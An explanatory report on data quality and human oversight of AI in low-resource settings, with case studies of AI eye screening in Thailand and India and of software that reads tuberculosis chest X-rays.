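# Data quality and human oversight of AI in developing countries

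## What good data and effective oversight require, and why poor settings make both hard

Artificial intelligence (AI) systems in developing countries screen patients for disease, estimate household incomes for health insurance, help decide who receives subsidised food and remove posts from social media. To build most of them, developers run a program that finds patterns in many past examples, and the resulting model scores new cases. Getting the right result depends on the program, but also on data quality (how well the examples and records match the people and events they describe) and human oversight (people watching the system and stepping in when it goes wrong). Both require money and skilled labour, which are scarce in low-resource settings. The term covers any place short of trained staff, money, equipment, connectivity or records. A low-resource language is one with little text or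 speech to train on.

### Training data and operational data

Training data are the examples from which developers build a model. Operational data are the images, records or answers that staff give the model in daily use. Different people can correct them, and at different times. A hospital can retake a blurred X-ray, but it cannot correct the X-rays that a company abroad used years earlier to train the model, and usually it cannot even look at them.

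Researchers divide data quality into different sets of properties. *AI-driven quality enhancement of medical datasets* (2026) uses seven. Four of those, plus label quality, cover most of the problems that arise in practice. The failures described below all come from *Everyone wants to do the model work, not the data work* (Sambasivan, Kapania and colleagues, 2021), a Google Research study based on interviews with AI developers in India, Africa and the United States.

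- Accuracy: the values agree with the true state of things. A clean-energy team guessed at missing timestamps and ended up pairing satellite images with power-plant readings from other times.
- Completeness: the required fields and records are there. Field staff on a wildlife project forgot to reset a GPS app, which then logged a position every hour instead of every five minutes.
- Timeliness: the data are current. A developer working on COVID-19 found that assumptions from day 1 of the pandemic were useless by day 100.
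- Representativeness: the data cover the whole population the system will serve, including its subgroups. One Indian developer worried about taking 90% of the data from a single hospital and expecting the model to work everywhere.
- Label quality: the answer attached to each training example ("cancer", "claim rejected") is right. Another Indian developer put the error rate in insurers' past decisions on claims at 10–15%, and those decisions were the labels.

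Bad labels are probably the worst of these problems because they look accurate. The insurance developer had no way to correct the old decisions, so the model reproduced them.

### Distribution shift

Data can have all five properties and still be unsuitable for the task. Some of the developers whom Sambasivan and colleagues interviewed had built eye-disease models on clean images. In the clinic, small specks of dust on the images made the models miss the disease. This is distribution shift, a difference between the data a model was built on and the data it receives in use. It can also occur later, even if the software doesn't change. *Artificial Intelligence in Healthcare* (2026) lists the usual causes as new kinds of patients, new devices, changed coding systems, and a disease becoming more or less common.

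A model imported from a rich country was trained on a different population from the one it will serve. Hospitals in poorer countries often have few digitised records to train on, as *Generalizability assessment of AI models across hospitals* (2024) explains, so they use algorithms developed on patients elsewhere. It is less clear how much accuracy they lose as a result. *Navigating ethical, regulatory, and implementation barriers to AI in healthcare* reports that over 60% of AI tools in poorer countries rely on rich-country datasets, and that locally trained models have 25–30% higher predictive validity.

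Individual comparisons look milder:

- *Evaluating AI-driven precision oncology for breast cancer in low- and middle-income countries* (2026) reports a consistent but often small decline. One model that predicts response to a cancer drug went from 0.9956 to 0.9795 when researchers moved it from a mostly Western dataset to patients in Guangdong, China. (The measure is the chance that the model ranks a random true case above a random non-case.)
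- For chest X-rays in Vietnam, *Classifying abnormalities in chest radiographs from Vietnam using deep learning* gives a locally trained model an F1-score of 0.668. An earlier system, built on foreign data and tested on Vietnamese images, had scored 0.653. F1 is a mark out of 1 that falls with both missed cases and false alarms, and a gap of 0.015 between two separate studies means very little.
- An eye-screening model from Singapore held up well in Zambia. According to *Virtual medicine*, it found 92% of the patients who needed referral and correctly passed 89% of the rest.

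An imported system may still work well, but the only way to know is local validation, which means testing it on the local population, equipment and workflow. A fairly cheap method is what *Generating Real‐World Evidence From AI Deployed in Health Systems* (2026) calls silent deployment. The tool runs in the background, nobody acts on its output, and staff later compare that output with what happened to the patients.

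Most published studies of medical AI do not test the model on data from a new source. *Artificial intelligence in surgical care within low-income and middle-income countries* (2026) found 475 studies, most of which tested a model only on past data from the same source as the training data. *Artificial intelligence for women's reproductive health* (2026), a review of 116 studies from rich and poor countries, found that 75.5% had no test on outside data.

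### Sensitivity, specificity and the threshold

A screening model usually produces a score, and someone has to choose the threshold above which that score triggers action. The choice affects both sensitivity, the share of true cases the model flags, and specificity, the share of non-cases it correctly leaves unflagged. For a given model, moving the threshold to improve one worsens the other.

The Vietnamese X-ray model shows by how much. Its developers reported 69.1% sensitivity with specificity held at 90%, and 71.9% specificity with sensitivity held at 90%. Suppose a clinic takes 1,000 X-rays, of which 100 are abnormal:

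| | Strict threshold | Loose threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Abnormal, flagged | 69 | 90 |
| Abnormal, missed | 31 | 10 |
| Normal, flagged | 90 | 253 |
| Normal, passed | 810 | 647 |
| Sensitivity | 69% | 90% |
| Specificity | 90% | 72% |
| Total flagged for follow-up | 159 | 343 |

The loose threshold finds 21 more sick people but also sends 163 more healthy ones for follow-up. That may well be worthwhile if there is a radiologist on site. If the nearest one is a day's bus ride away, 343 referrals could overwhelm the service, and some of the 90 sick people might never be seen.

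The share of patients with abnormal X-rays matters too. In a village where only 10 people in 1,000 have one, the same model with the loose threshold will flag 9 true cases and about 278 false ones, even if its sensitivity and specificity stay the same. A health worker who learns from experience to ignore the alarms is acting reasonably, but she can't then be relied on to catch the 9 true cases.

### Forms of oversight

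In *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025), the European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), which oversees data protection in EU institutions, describes human oversight as active involvement by at least one person who monitors a system, evaluates its decisions and can intervene. In practice, oversight takes several forms, which require very different amounts of labour.

In the most familiar form of oversight, known as a human in the loop, a person must review or approve each output before it takes effect. The EDPS considers checks on a live system potentially the most consequential kind, since the reviewer can stop a mistake before it hurts anyone. Reviewing every output takes staff time on each case.

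Monitoring a running system takes less work. The software acts first, and staff watch it and handle the cases it flags as uncertain or exceptional. *Generating Real‐World Evidence From AI Deployed in Health Systems* calls this a "human on the loop".

Auditors review decisions after they are made, mostly in bulk. They draw a sample of decisions, or look at error rates by district or sex, and may order a change to the system. An audit comes too late for the people in the sample, but it can reveal patterns that are not visible in any single case.

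Oversight can also start with an appeal from the person affected. Yu (2026), in *Preventive governance for patient‐centred medical AI*, argues that patients should be able to question an AI-based recommendation and obtain human review. Yu also points out that a right to refuse AI is useful only if there is a reasonable alternative, which a clinic without a specialist may not have.

*Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes real-time oversight of single outputs from systemic oversight, in which developers or managers review results over days or weeks and then retrain or redesign the system. It adds a compliance layer that enforces rules and contracts. A radiologist who corrects one patient's report is doing real-time oversight, but she is badly placed to notice that the model has been getting slowly worse since the hospital bought a new scanner.

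How much human oversight a system needs should depend on the risk. *Artificial Intelligence in Healthcare* suggests that an audit after the fact may be enough for administrative tasks, while diagnosis and treatment need stronger checks beforehand. But where nobody is available to check, requiring a human to approve every result can mean no result at all. This argument arises most sharply over tuberculosis X-rays. Oversight is also a legal question, since the EU's AI Act requires it for high-risk systems and Vietnam now has its own AI law.

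### What an overseer needs

Putting a person in the loop achieves little by itself. Davy van de Sande, Nicoleta Economou-Zavlanos and Michel van Genderen made this case in a 2026 comment in the journal npj Digital Medicine. Duke Health's *Meaningful oversight of medical AI beyond human in the loop* summarises the four conditions they set for a clinician's judgment to protect patients:

1. Knowledge of the system.
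2. Time to assess its outputs.
3. Authority to challenge its recommendations.
4. Practical ability to intervene.

Meaningful human oversight requires people who meet all four conditions, because having one does not make up for lacking another. A senior doctor with forty patients waiting has no time for oversight, even with full authority to overrule the AI. A well-trained nurse with a free afternoon may not be allowed to overrule it.

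Poland's public employment service failed to meet several of these requirements. Between 2014 and 2019 it used an algorithm to sort jobseekers into three categories, which determined how much help they got. Advisers were formally allowed to override the category, but the EDPS reports that they had heavy workloads, too little training and no clear guidance on when to do so, and that some local managers discouraged or forbade it.

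Willingness may belong on the list too. *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* (Sterz et al., 2024) proposes a different set of four conditions: causal power, epistemic access (roughly, knowing enough about the system and the situation), self-control and "fitting intentions", meaning that the overseer wants to reduce the risk. Australia's Robodebt scheme, which compared tax data with welfare claims and issued debt notices, shows why intentions matter. According to the EDPS, staff had the power and the understanding to stop wrong notices, but management rewarded the number issued, and many employees passed them without proper review.

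Even for a willing overseer, rejecting an AI tool's output can be harder than accepting it. *Clinician in the loop* (Toro-Tobon, 2026) describes an AI tool that flags a thyroid cyst as probable cancer when the doctor can see on the ultrasound that it is harmless. Accepting the flag leads to unnecessary care, but rejecting it means extra documentation, a worried patient to reassure, and legal liability if the tool turns out to be right. A tired doctor is therefore likely to accept it.

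Another problem is automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output even when it is wrong. In a 2023 mammogram study that the EDPS cites, radiologists at every level of experience became much less accurate when the AI's suggestion was wrong. Trials in Pakistan have since tested doctors working with a faulty AI.

### How bad data defeat a good reviewer

Suppose a nurse types a child's weight as 28 kg instead of 18. Software correctly calculates a drug dose from that weight, and a pharmacist has to approve it. She knows the drug, has enough time, and can reject any dose. But if she has only the screen, she will see that the dose is right for 28 kg and approve it. To catch the error, she needs to see the child, weigh the child, or check last month's record.

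The four conditions therefore depend on evidence from outside the record under review. Gaube and colleagues treat this as a matter of "information availability". The clues they say an overseer needs include disagreement between the model's output and valid external benchmarks, and signs that the place of use does not match the training data. When such clues are hidden, late or scattered across several systems, monitoring gets worse however diligent the overseer is.

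Faults in training data are even harder to see from the bedside. *Artificial Intelligence in Gastroenterology* (2026) argues that specialists should not be held responsible for everything, because they cannot inspect the training data or detect a change in the patient mix on their own. It says developers should be responsible for documenting limits and validating updates, and hospitals for local testing and monitoring. Audits can fail in the same way as the pharmacist. An auditor who compares a claims model with the insurer's own past decisions will find close agreement, because the model learned to repeat the mistakes in 10–15% of them.

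Appeals have an advantage here because people often know things about themselves that no official record contains. The mother, for example, knows what her child weighs and can say so in an appeal, provided that she learns about the decision and that somebody with the power to change it will listen.

### What is particular to poorer countries

Weak oversight and bad data also occur in rich countries, including Poland and Australia. The best early evidence on how developing countries differ is an interview study by Sambasivan and colleagues. Between May and July 2020 they spoke to 53 people who were building AI for high-stakes uses such as cancer detection, credit and landslide warning. Of these, 23 worked in or on India, 16 on the United States and 14 on East and West African countries.

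They coined the term "data cascades" for chains of events in which an early data problem causes growing damage later on. Of the 53, 92% had experienced at least one cascade and 45.3% had seen two or more in a single project. Some cascades took two or three years to surface. The percentages count what developers reported about their own work, so they do not mean that 92% of AI projects fail. The study traced the cascades to four sources, and converting its regional percentages back into people gives this:

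| Source of the cascade | India (of 23) | East and West Africa (of 14) | United States (of 16) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Messy physical conditions | 13 | 6 | 10 |
| Too little expertise in the subject area | 11 | 8 | 4 |
| Conflicting rewards | 7 | 8 | 2 |
| Poor documentation between organisations | 4 | 5 | 2 |

The groups of developers are very small and some participants were recruited through personal contacts, so small differences between the groups are not meaningful. American developers had trouble with dust, weather and shifting cameras about as often as the others. The groups differed more in whether someone who knew the subject took part and whether the people gathering the data had any reason to do it well. American developers could mostly use existing satellite, sensor and public data, while most of those in India and Africa had to collect data from scratch through nurses, farmers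 or patrollers who already had a full day's work. One Indian community health worker earned 3,000 rupees a month regardless of the quality of the data, and eventually lost interest.

Some facts were never recorded in any database. Sambasivan and colleagues give the example of how far rural people walk to fetch water. Income is a more consequential example. A woman who sells vegetables by the road has no payslip or tax file, so a government has to estimate her income from other information, and a reviewer has no official figure to check the estimate against.

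*Deploying medical AI in low-resource settings* (Al-Ganad, Al-Shahdhi and colleagues, 2026), a scoping review by a team in Yemen, covered 44 studies from 2015 to January 2026. Data problems came up in 36 of them and weak infrastructure in 34. Paper or fragmented records appeared in 30 studies, unstable electricity in 28, staff with little knowledge of AI or data in 27, and poor internet in 26.

These counts are rough, because about nine titles seem to appear twice in the review's list of studies under different years. They also measure how often authors raise a problem rather than how often clinics suffer it. The general ranking is still believable. Power cuts and missing connections also make oversight harder, since a supervisor in the capital cannot monitor a clinic that is offline.

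The 2020 interviews were mainly about data, while *Human-AI Interaction in Low- and Middle-Income Countries* (2026) also covers the people who are supposed to oversee AI. It draws on interviews with 21 health-AI researchers and innovators in 13 countries, recruited among grantees of a Canadian development funder. They regarded human oversight as indispensable, partly because so many models rely on data from rich countries and need a local expert to spot what does not fit. They also reported that such experts are scarce, that many developers, regulators and researchers have no formal training in AI ethics or governance, and that projects rely on foreigners. One participant described a model that was 99% accurate but had very little practical use.

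Short-term funding makes the shortage worse over time. Many of the projects that Al-Ganad and colleagues reviewed were pilots that relied on short-term donor funds. When the funds stopped, nobody paid for updates, and the trained staff, who were best able to notice the system's errors, left.

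## Eye screening by nurses in Thailand and India

Diabetic retinopathy is damage from diabetes to the small blood vessels of the retina, the light-sensitive layer at the back of the eye. About a third of people with diabetes have it, according to *Evaluation of the degree of agreement in the diagnosis of diabetic retinopathy*, and it can lead to permanent sight loss without earlier symptoms. Laser treatment and injections into the eye can stop or slow it, but they work best early. Guidelines therefore recommend a yearly eye examination for everyone with diabetes, even those who see well.

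Doctors grade the disease as mild, moderate, severe or proliferative. In the proliferative stage, fragile new vessels grow on the retina. Patients can also develop macular oedema, a swelling at the centre of the retina, at any stage.

### From photograph to referral

In 2020 Thailand had about 4.5 million people with diabetes and only 200 retina specialists, as MIT Technology Review reported in *Google’s medical AI was super accurate in a lab*. The health ministry wanted to screen 60% of people with diabetes every year. If the specialists had read all the eye photographs, each would have had to assess about 54 patients every working day, in addition to treating patients.

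Thailand has run a free national screening programme since 2013. *Longitudinal Screening for Diabetic Retinopathy in a Nationwide Screening Program* describes how staff photograph the retina without using drops to widen the pupil, and how trained graders in each region decide who should see an ophthalmologist.

*A Human-Centered Evaluation of a Deep Learning System Deployed in Clinics* (Beede, Baylor and colleagues, 2020) describes how the screening worked in practice. A nurse photographed the eye and made a first assessment. Most nurses felt able to tell whether an eye was diseased, but not how badly. "I know if it's not normal, but I don't know what to call it," one of them said. They emailed the normal-looking images to an ophthalmologist in batches covering several weeks, and the answers typically came back one to two weeks later. Some nurses sent worrying images by instant message and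 usually heard back within days. According to MIT Technology Review, the longest waits were 10 weeks.

Google designed its software to respond in under ten minutes, while the patient was still in the clinic. The nurse uploaded the photograph to a remote server, and the program returned a result and a recommendation on referral. If the photograph was too poor, the program returned no grade.

### The field study in 11 Thai clinics

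Beede and her co-authors, most of them at Google, visited 11 clinics in the provinces of Pathum Thani and Chiang Mai over eight months. They watched nurses screen patients and interviewed them about the old and new procedures. A separate study in the same period measured the software's accuracy, so the fieldwork provides little evidence about how often the software was right, but it shows what happened in the clinics.

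The software rejected more than a fifth of the images. Nurses were photographing dozens of patients an hour, often in poor light, and developers had trained the model on high-quality scans. Under the study's original rules, a patient with a rejected image had to see a specialist at another clinic on another day. This was difficult for patients who had no car or could not easily take time off work. Nurses were especially frustrated when they could see no sign of disease in the rejected photograph, and some spent time retaking or editing images so that the software would accept them.

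Slow internet connections caused a different problem. One nurse said that patients had been waiting since 6 a.m. and that the clinic could screen only 10 of them in the first two hours. The old method also needed a connection, but staff could wait until the evening to send an email.

Some nurses discouraged patients from joining the study because they worried about the time and money patients would have to spend on an on-the-spot referral. NZ Optics' *Adding a human perspective to AI* mentions this only briefly, but if nurses steered away the patients who would have found travel hardest, the accuracy study may have over-represented people who were easier to refer.

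The tool also let nurses act at once on a positive result. Beede described one nurse, who had screened 1,000 patients on her own, as "unstoppable" with it. Before using it, several nurses had hoped its results would support their own readings, which the doctors at their clinics tended to dismiss.

These nurses had some relevant knowledge and could see the patient, but they had no authority to pass an eye if the software had rejected the photograph. It isn't obvious that they should have had it, since their skill at reading the photographs varied a lot. Google instead replaced automatic referral with a review by eye specialists, who checked rejected images alongside the patient's medical records (Beede, 2020, *Healthcare AI systems that put people at the center*). The review took a specialist a few minutes and could save a patient a day's travel.

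### Why a strict quality gate moves the cost to patients

A quality gate is a software check on whether an image is good enough to grade. A blur or a dark patch may hide the small haemorrhages that reveal the disease, so a program that grades such an image may report a diseased eye as healthy. With a strict gate, the program grades only clear images and makes fewer mistakes.

Researchers usually calculate sensitivity and specificity only from the images that the software accepted. Stricter acceptance criteria exclude more hard cases, so the published accuracy can rise while more patients leave without a result.

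*Performance of a Deep Learning Diabetic Retinopathy Algorithm in India* (Brant, Singh and colleagues, 2025) explains that Google deliberately set its threshold for rejecting photographs to favour accurate diagnosis over grading more patients, and that each institution could in principle choose its own. In the Aravind chain of eye hospitals in southern India, which uses Google's system, the software rejected 947 of 4,537 photographs (20.9%) as unfit for retinopathy grading, while a panel of ophthalmologists rejected 596 (13.1%). The software therefore rejected at least 351 photographs that the doctors could read. It rejected 32.5% of photographs from patients over 60 and 14.9% from everyone else, probably because older patients more often have cloudy lenses and pupils that do not open fully.

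To translate this into trips, suppose the clinic screens 1,000 patients and refers everyone whose photographs are unreadable. Suppose also that one in ten patients has sight-threatening disease, whether or not their photographs are readable. Brant and colleagues found about that rate in readable photographs.

| | 20% unreadable | 5% unreadable |
|---|---|---|
| Patients referred because of the photograph | 200 | 50 |
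| Of these, patients with sight-threatening disease | 20 | 5 |
| Unnecessary trips | 180 | 45 |

Cutting the share of unreadable photographs from 20% to 5% prevents 135 unnecessary trips per 1,000 patients. The true number is probably smaller, since a patient whose photograph failed because of a cataract may need to see an ophthalmologist anyway.

How a clinic gets to 5% also matters. If it loosens the gate, the software will grade 150 more poor photographs, 15 of them from people with serious disease, and it will miss some of those cases. Taking better photographs avoids this problem. Aravind's staff take up to three photographs of each eye and use drops to widen the pupil if all of them fail. In *Real-World Evaluation of AI-Driven Diabetic Retinopathy Screening in Public Health Settings*, Duggal, Chauhan and colleagues reported that 26% of images at a public health centre in Punjab were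 unreadable, which they attributed to uncontrolled lighting and power problems. They sealed the windows of a room, had patients sit in the dark for at least two minutes to widen their pupils, and reinforced the equipment. The readable share rose to 95.6%.

### The prospective study in Thailand

*Real-time diabetic retinopathy screening by deep learning* (Raumviboonsuk, Nganthavee and colleagues, 2022) is the accuracy study that ran alongside the fieldwork. It took place at nine primary care sites between December 2018 and March 2020, and its analysis included 7,651 patients. The software gave its recommendation during the visit, and a regional retina specialist then read every image as a safety measure. A separate panel of retina specialists supplied the reference answers.

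| Vision-threatening disease | Software | Specialists reading every image |
|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity | 91.4% | 84.8% |
| Specificity | 95.4% | 95.5% |

Of every 100 patients with vision-threatening disease, the software missed about 9 and the specialists checking it missed about 15. A less sensitive second reader can still be useful if the two miss different patients and either can trigger a referral. If their misses were unrelated, both would miss only about one patient in 100. The real number is surely higher, because a photograph that is hard for a program to read is often hard for a doctor too.

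In an earlier comparison on 25,326 stored Thai images, the programme's ordinary graders found 74% of the cases that needed referral and the software found 97%, according to *Deep learning versus human graders for classifying diabetic retinopathy severity*. The comparison used only gradable images, so it provides no evidence about patients turned away by an image-quality check. Still, it weakens the assumption that a human reader is automatically safer than the software.

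The clinics referred 2,412 patients, or 31.5%, for retinopathy, macular oedema, unreadable images or poor vision. If Thailand met its 60% screening target and referred patients at the same rate, about 850,000 people a year would need an appointment, or more than 4,000 for each retina specialist. General ophthalmologists could take many of them, but they would have to give up other work.

Yuan and Lee (2022), in *Artificial intelligence deployment in diabetic retinopathy*, gave two reasons for caution about the result. The expected benefits, such as patients being more likely to attend if told immediately that they need to, were "implied but unproven". The study also used retina specialists as its second readers, whereas the graders in Thailand's national programme are not. A national rollout with the existing graders would therefore have a weaker check than the study had.

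### The audit at 45 sites in southern India

Aravind started working with Google and its sister company Verily in 2018 and has since used the software on more than 600,000 patients in the state of Tamil Nadu. Developers had trained it on more than 130,000 images from EyePACS, a US-based collection, and on three datasets from Indian hospitals.

About once a quarter, the researchers drew a random sample of photographs from the system's users. Three American ophthalmologists, from a pool of 20, graded each photograph. The published results cover 4,537 Aravind patients at 45 sites between January 2019 and July 2023, a little under 1% of those screened. As far as Brant and colleagues know, this was the first large report on how an approved eye-screening AI performed after its release.

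For severe or proliferative retinopathy, sensitivity was 97.0% and specificity 96.4%. The software graded four severe cases as "moderate", but moderate cases also qualified for referral, so all 146 severe cases in the sample were referred. When the researchers included macular oedema in the definition of sight-threatening disease, sensitivity was 95.9%, specificity was 94.9%, and 3.7% of patients with such disease got no referral.

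The perfect score was partly due to the rule that clinics refer everyone with an unreadable photograph. Four misses at 97.0% sensitivity imply about 133 severe cases among the photographs that the software accepted, so it must have rejected about a dozen of the 146. The clinics at Aravind referred those patients only because of this rule, the same burdensome one that frustrated the Thai nurses.

Finding no misses in 146 cases is also compatible with a true miss rate of up to about 2%, so "0%" is more precise than the sample allows. Brant and colleagues estimate that the programme has referred at least 22,200 patients with severe disease, and 2% of them is more than 400 people. Half of untreated eyes with severe proliferative disease go blind within five years. The researchers also left out photographs on which the three graders could not agree, which were presumably among the hardest. Several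 of the authors work for Google or Verily. I would not dismiss the result for any of these reasons.

### Reading every image or auditing a sample

Thailand's study and Aravind's programme checked the same company's software in very different ways. Aravind's audit took about 13,600 readings, three for each sampled patient. That is about 2% of the 600,000 readings needed for a specialist to check every patient's photographs once, but Brant and colleagues still call the process costly.

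The extra money makes it possible to correct a mistake in time to help that patient. An audit usually comes too late for that, and a small audit is also slow to reveal a change in the software. The 146 severe cases came from about 18 quarters, or about eight per quarter. If a software update caused the program to start missing one severe case in ten, there would be a 43% chance that the next quarterly sample contained no missed cases. Problems at a single clinic are even harder to detect, because 4,537 photographs across 45 sites is about 100 per site in four and a half years, with perhaps three severe cases among them.

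Averages can hide large differences between sites. In *Evaluating a Deep Learning Diabetic Retinopathy Grading System*, Nunez do Rio, Nderitu and colleagues (2022) tested another product on photographs that field workers took with handheld cameras, going from house to house in 20 parts of India. The software had been built on images of widened pupils, but the field workers didn't use drops to widen them. Overall, it identified 72% of the eyes that needed a hospital visit, either for disease or because the image was unreadable, compared with 95% at the best site. At some sites more than 30% of the images were unreadable. The software was given one view of each eye while the human graders had several, which made the comparison somewhat unfair but doesn't explain the gap between sites.

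A clinic can track the share of images rejected each week without paying a doctor to read them, and a sudden rise would suggest a dirty lens or a broken window blind. Specialists could then concentrate on patients with rejected images and a sample of those the software has cleared, because a false all-clear otherwise goes uncorrected until the next screening. An ophthalmologist will examine patients with a positive result anyway, if they attend, and correct any false alarms.

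The role of ophthalmologists at Aravind already varied by site. They reviewed cases remotely for its small vision centres and examined every patient at its large hospitals. Diabetes clinics relied on the photograph and the software's grade without an ophthalmologist, much as some tuberculosis programmes now use software with no human reader. The audit matters most at those clinics because it is the only check there on patients the software has passed.

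### A public health centre in Punjab

Aravind is an experienced eye-care organisation, so its results may not carry over to an ordinary government clinic. The study by Duggal and colleagues, which an Indian government policy body funded, is a better guide to that setting. To validate the software locally, the researchers first invited five companies to test their products on 250 people with diabetes around Chandigarh. One company declined, and a product approved by the US Food and Drug Administration left the trial after interim results showed low specificity. One of the remaining three flagged disease in 446 of 500 eyes, while the reference grader found it in 133. The best had 68% sensitivity and 96% specificity. Its developer spent four months improving it before the researchers installed it at a community health centre in Moga district, where an optometrist photographed 343 patients between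 February and June 2022.

The study reports that sensitivity for any retinopathy then rose to 99.6%, while specificity fell to 64.7%. Its own counts contradict this, because the software flagged 124 eyes and the human graders found disease in 189, so it caught at most 66% of them. All the published figures are consistent if the two labels were swapped, making sensitivity 64.7% and specificity 99.6%. If so, the software missed about a third of the diseased eyes, and the four months of work brought no improvement on this measure. The software found 79% of cases serious enough to refer, but only 26.5% of eyes with macular oedema.

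The software's check on image quality was also far too loose. Human graders judged 50 of the 686 eyes unreadable, but the software rejected only 4. It accepted all 21 of the unreadable eyes that were clouded by cataracts. A patient with a cataract could therefore get a reassuring result about a retina that the camera had barely captured. In Thailand, by contrast, the nurses knew when the software had failed to produce an answer.

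### Whether patients reach a doctor

Even a correct referral protects a patient's sight only if the patient acts on it. In Punjab the researchers tried to phone the 64 patients they had referred and reached 28. Only nine had gone for a further examination, and five of the visits were to facilities with no eye care. At least 14% of the referred patients therefore went, and the share may be higher because some of the 36 whom the researchers could not reach may also have gone. Eleven patients said they had not gone because of the harvest.

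The programmes have kept growing. In March 2026, Hassidim and Chou reported in *Google Research at The Check Up* a total of more than one million screenings across India, Thailand and Australia, with results in as little as two minutes. Google's licensing partners aim to provide 6 million free screenings in India and Thailand over ten years, according to CRSToday Europe. These figures are counts of people photographed and don't show how many of those with disease got treatment.

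Giving patients their results sooner seems to increase attendance after referral. *The AI-Augmented Ophthalmologist for chronic ocular diseases*, a 2026 review, cites a trial in Rwanda in which some patients received the software's result immediately and others waited for a human grader. Attendance after referral was 51.5% in the first group and 39.6% in the second.

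## Tuberculosis X-rays read by software in place of people

Tuberculosis (TB) is a bacterial disease, usually of the lungs, that drugs can cure. It still killed an estimated 1.23 million people in 2024, more than any other single infectious agent, as Phillips, Galvan and colleagues (2026) report in *Implementing computer‑aided detection for TB active case finding*. Of the 10.7 million people who fell ill that year, health services failed to diagnose or report about 2.4 million. Many people with TB have no symptoms and so never go to a clinic. To find them, screening teams take X-ray machines to crowded districts, prisons and other high-risk places, but many of the countries with the most TB have too few radiologists to read the X-rays.

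The World Health Organization (WHO) allows tuberculosis (TB) programmes to have software read X-rays without a human reader. In Thailand's eye study, by contrast, a specialist looked at every photograph after the software had graded it.

### Scores, thresholds and laboratory tests

The software, called computer-aided detection (CAD), is a neural network trained to recognise the marks TB leaves on a chest X-ray. It colours suspicious areas on a heat map and gives the X-ray a score, from 0 to 100 or from 0 to 1 depending on the product. Staff ask anyone who scores above a threshold for a sample of sputum, the mucus coughed up from the lungs. A laboratory tests the sample, usually with Xpert, an automated test for the bacterium's DNA. People who score below the threshold go home, unless they have symptoms and the programme tests everyone with symptoms.

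A score of 60 does not mean a 60% chance of having TB. *Computer-aided detection pragmatic threshold calibration in TB active case finding* (Carnimeo, Phillips and colleagues, 2026) describes a screening project in Manila where 39% of the people tested who had scored 60 or more had TB, compared with 3.5% of those who had scored between 32 and 35.

Suppose a team screens 10,000 adults, of whom 100 have TB, and can choose between two thresholds:

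| | Lower threshold | Higher threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity | 90% | 80% |
| Specificity | 70% | 85% |
| People with TB sent for a test | 90 | 80 |
| People with TB missed | 10 | 20 |
| People without TB sent for a test | 2,970 | 1,485 |
| Total sent for a test | 3,060 | 1,565 |

The lower threshold finds 10 more people with TB but requires 1,495 more tests, or about 150 for each extra case. A laboratory that can run 30 tests a day would need 102 days at the lower threshold and 52 at the higher one. If results come back weeks late, some patients will have moved away, and the programme may lose part of the gain from the lower threshold.

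### What WHO recommends

In 2021 WHO recommended that CAD programs "may be used in place of human readers for interpreting digital chest X-rays". The recommendation applies to people aged 15 and over in populations where WHO recommends TB screening, and covers both screening (looking for disease in people who have not sought care) and triage (sorting patients who come to a clinic). It is conditional, so national programmes do not have to adopt it, and WHO rated the certainty of the evidence as low.

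The expert panel behind it had reviewed three products, CAD4TB, Lunit INSIGHT and qXR, without knowing which was which. According to WHO's *Summary of the evidence and rationale*, evaluators set each product's threshold to catch 90% of TB cases and compared its specificity with that of human readers. Results for both the software and the human readers varied a lot from place to place, and they overlapped so much that the panel saw little difference between the two. Some members pointed out that in many clinics a general doctor with no training in radiology reads the X-rays, and would probably do worse than the readers in the studies. The panel also noted as a drawback that the software could not detect lung diseases other than TB.

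WHO required later products to perform no worse in outside testing than the three that the panel had reviewed. On 11 June 2025 it approved six. *WHO approves six software products for the computer-aided detection of TB* (2025), EATG's reproduction of the WHO announcement, reports that FIND, a Geneva foundation, tested the software on its own independent platform and that a WHO advisory group judged the results in January 2025. The announcement gives no minimum sensitivity or specificity, but it states that anyone who screens positive needs a confirmatory test before starting treatment.

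In a draft specification for manufacturers, WHO (2024) covers only products intended to replace a human reader, not those intended to assist one. WHO still expects trained radiographers to operate these products. The radiographer has to take a usable image and notice any implant or other object that could mislead the software.

### Why the same score can mean different things

A threshold is valid only for the software version, equipment and population used to set it. *Beyond overall accuracy*, an October 2026 review by Chen, Pan and colleagues, describes a comparison of two versions of the Lunit software. The median score rose from 0.35 in the old version to 0.61 in the new one. At the old threshold, specificity fell from 45.8% to 23.1%. Among the 9,900 healthy people in the example above, that would mean about 7,600 false alarms instead of 5,400. Once the researchers reset the threshold,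 the new version again found 90% of cases with about the same specificity as the old one, so it was no worse at telling sick people from healthy ones.

Scores from different companies are not interchangeable. When researchers in South Africa ran 12 commercial products at a threshold of 0.5, sensitivity ranged from under 50% to 89.1%.

The software's accuracy depends on who is screened, because other conditions can look like TB on an X-ray and TB does not always show on one. People who have recovered from TB, for example, often have scars on their lungs. In the same South African comparison, qXR correctly passed 87.3% of healthy people who had never had TB but only 37.3% of those who had recovered from it. It would send the rest for a test. Raising the threshold for former patients would spare many of them an unnecessary test, but it could also miss those whose TB has come back.

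HIV can make tuberculosis harder for the software to detect, because a weakened immune system produces fainter or less typical signs on the X-ray. In a Zambian study that Chen and colleagues cite, the software found 90% of tuberculosis cases among people without HIV and 82% among people with it. Chen and colleagues conclude that a low score must never delay a laboratory test for someone with HIV who needs one.

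Staff in Manila told Phillips and colleagues that they could not keep their threshold if they switched to an X-ray machine with a different image quality.

### The South African evaluation

Most early evidence on CAD came from people who went to a clinic because they felt ill. Their disease tends to be more advanced and easier to see than that of people whom screening teams find at home. Scott, Perumal and colleagues (2025) therefore pooled data from five community screening studies in South Africa for *Clinical evaluation of computer-aided digital x-ray detection of pulmonary tuberculosis*. They compared 501 people whose TB was confirmed by Xpert or sputum culture with 938 who tested negative, all aged 15 or older. They scored the X-rays with CAD4TB version 7, whose developers had no part in the analysis.

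At the developer's threshold of 50 out of 100, the software missed 38% of the cases. It found 90% of them only when the threshold was lowered to 5, where its specificity was just 44.9%. WHO's target for a screening test at the time was over 90% sensitivity with over 70% specificity, and it issued new targets in August 2025.

The researchers then modelled what would happen if a programme screened 10,000 people, of whom 100 had TB:

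| | Xpert for everyone | Threshold 5 | Threshold 24 | Threshold 50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity of the software | – | 90.4% | 76.2% | 62.1% |
| Specificity of the software | – | 44.9% | 70.6% | 89.7% |
| Xpert tests | 10,000 | 5,545 | 2,987 | 1,082 |
| TB cases found | 65 | 59 | 50 | 40 |
| Healthy people diagnosed with TB | 198 | 109 | 58 | 20 |
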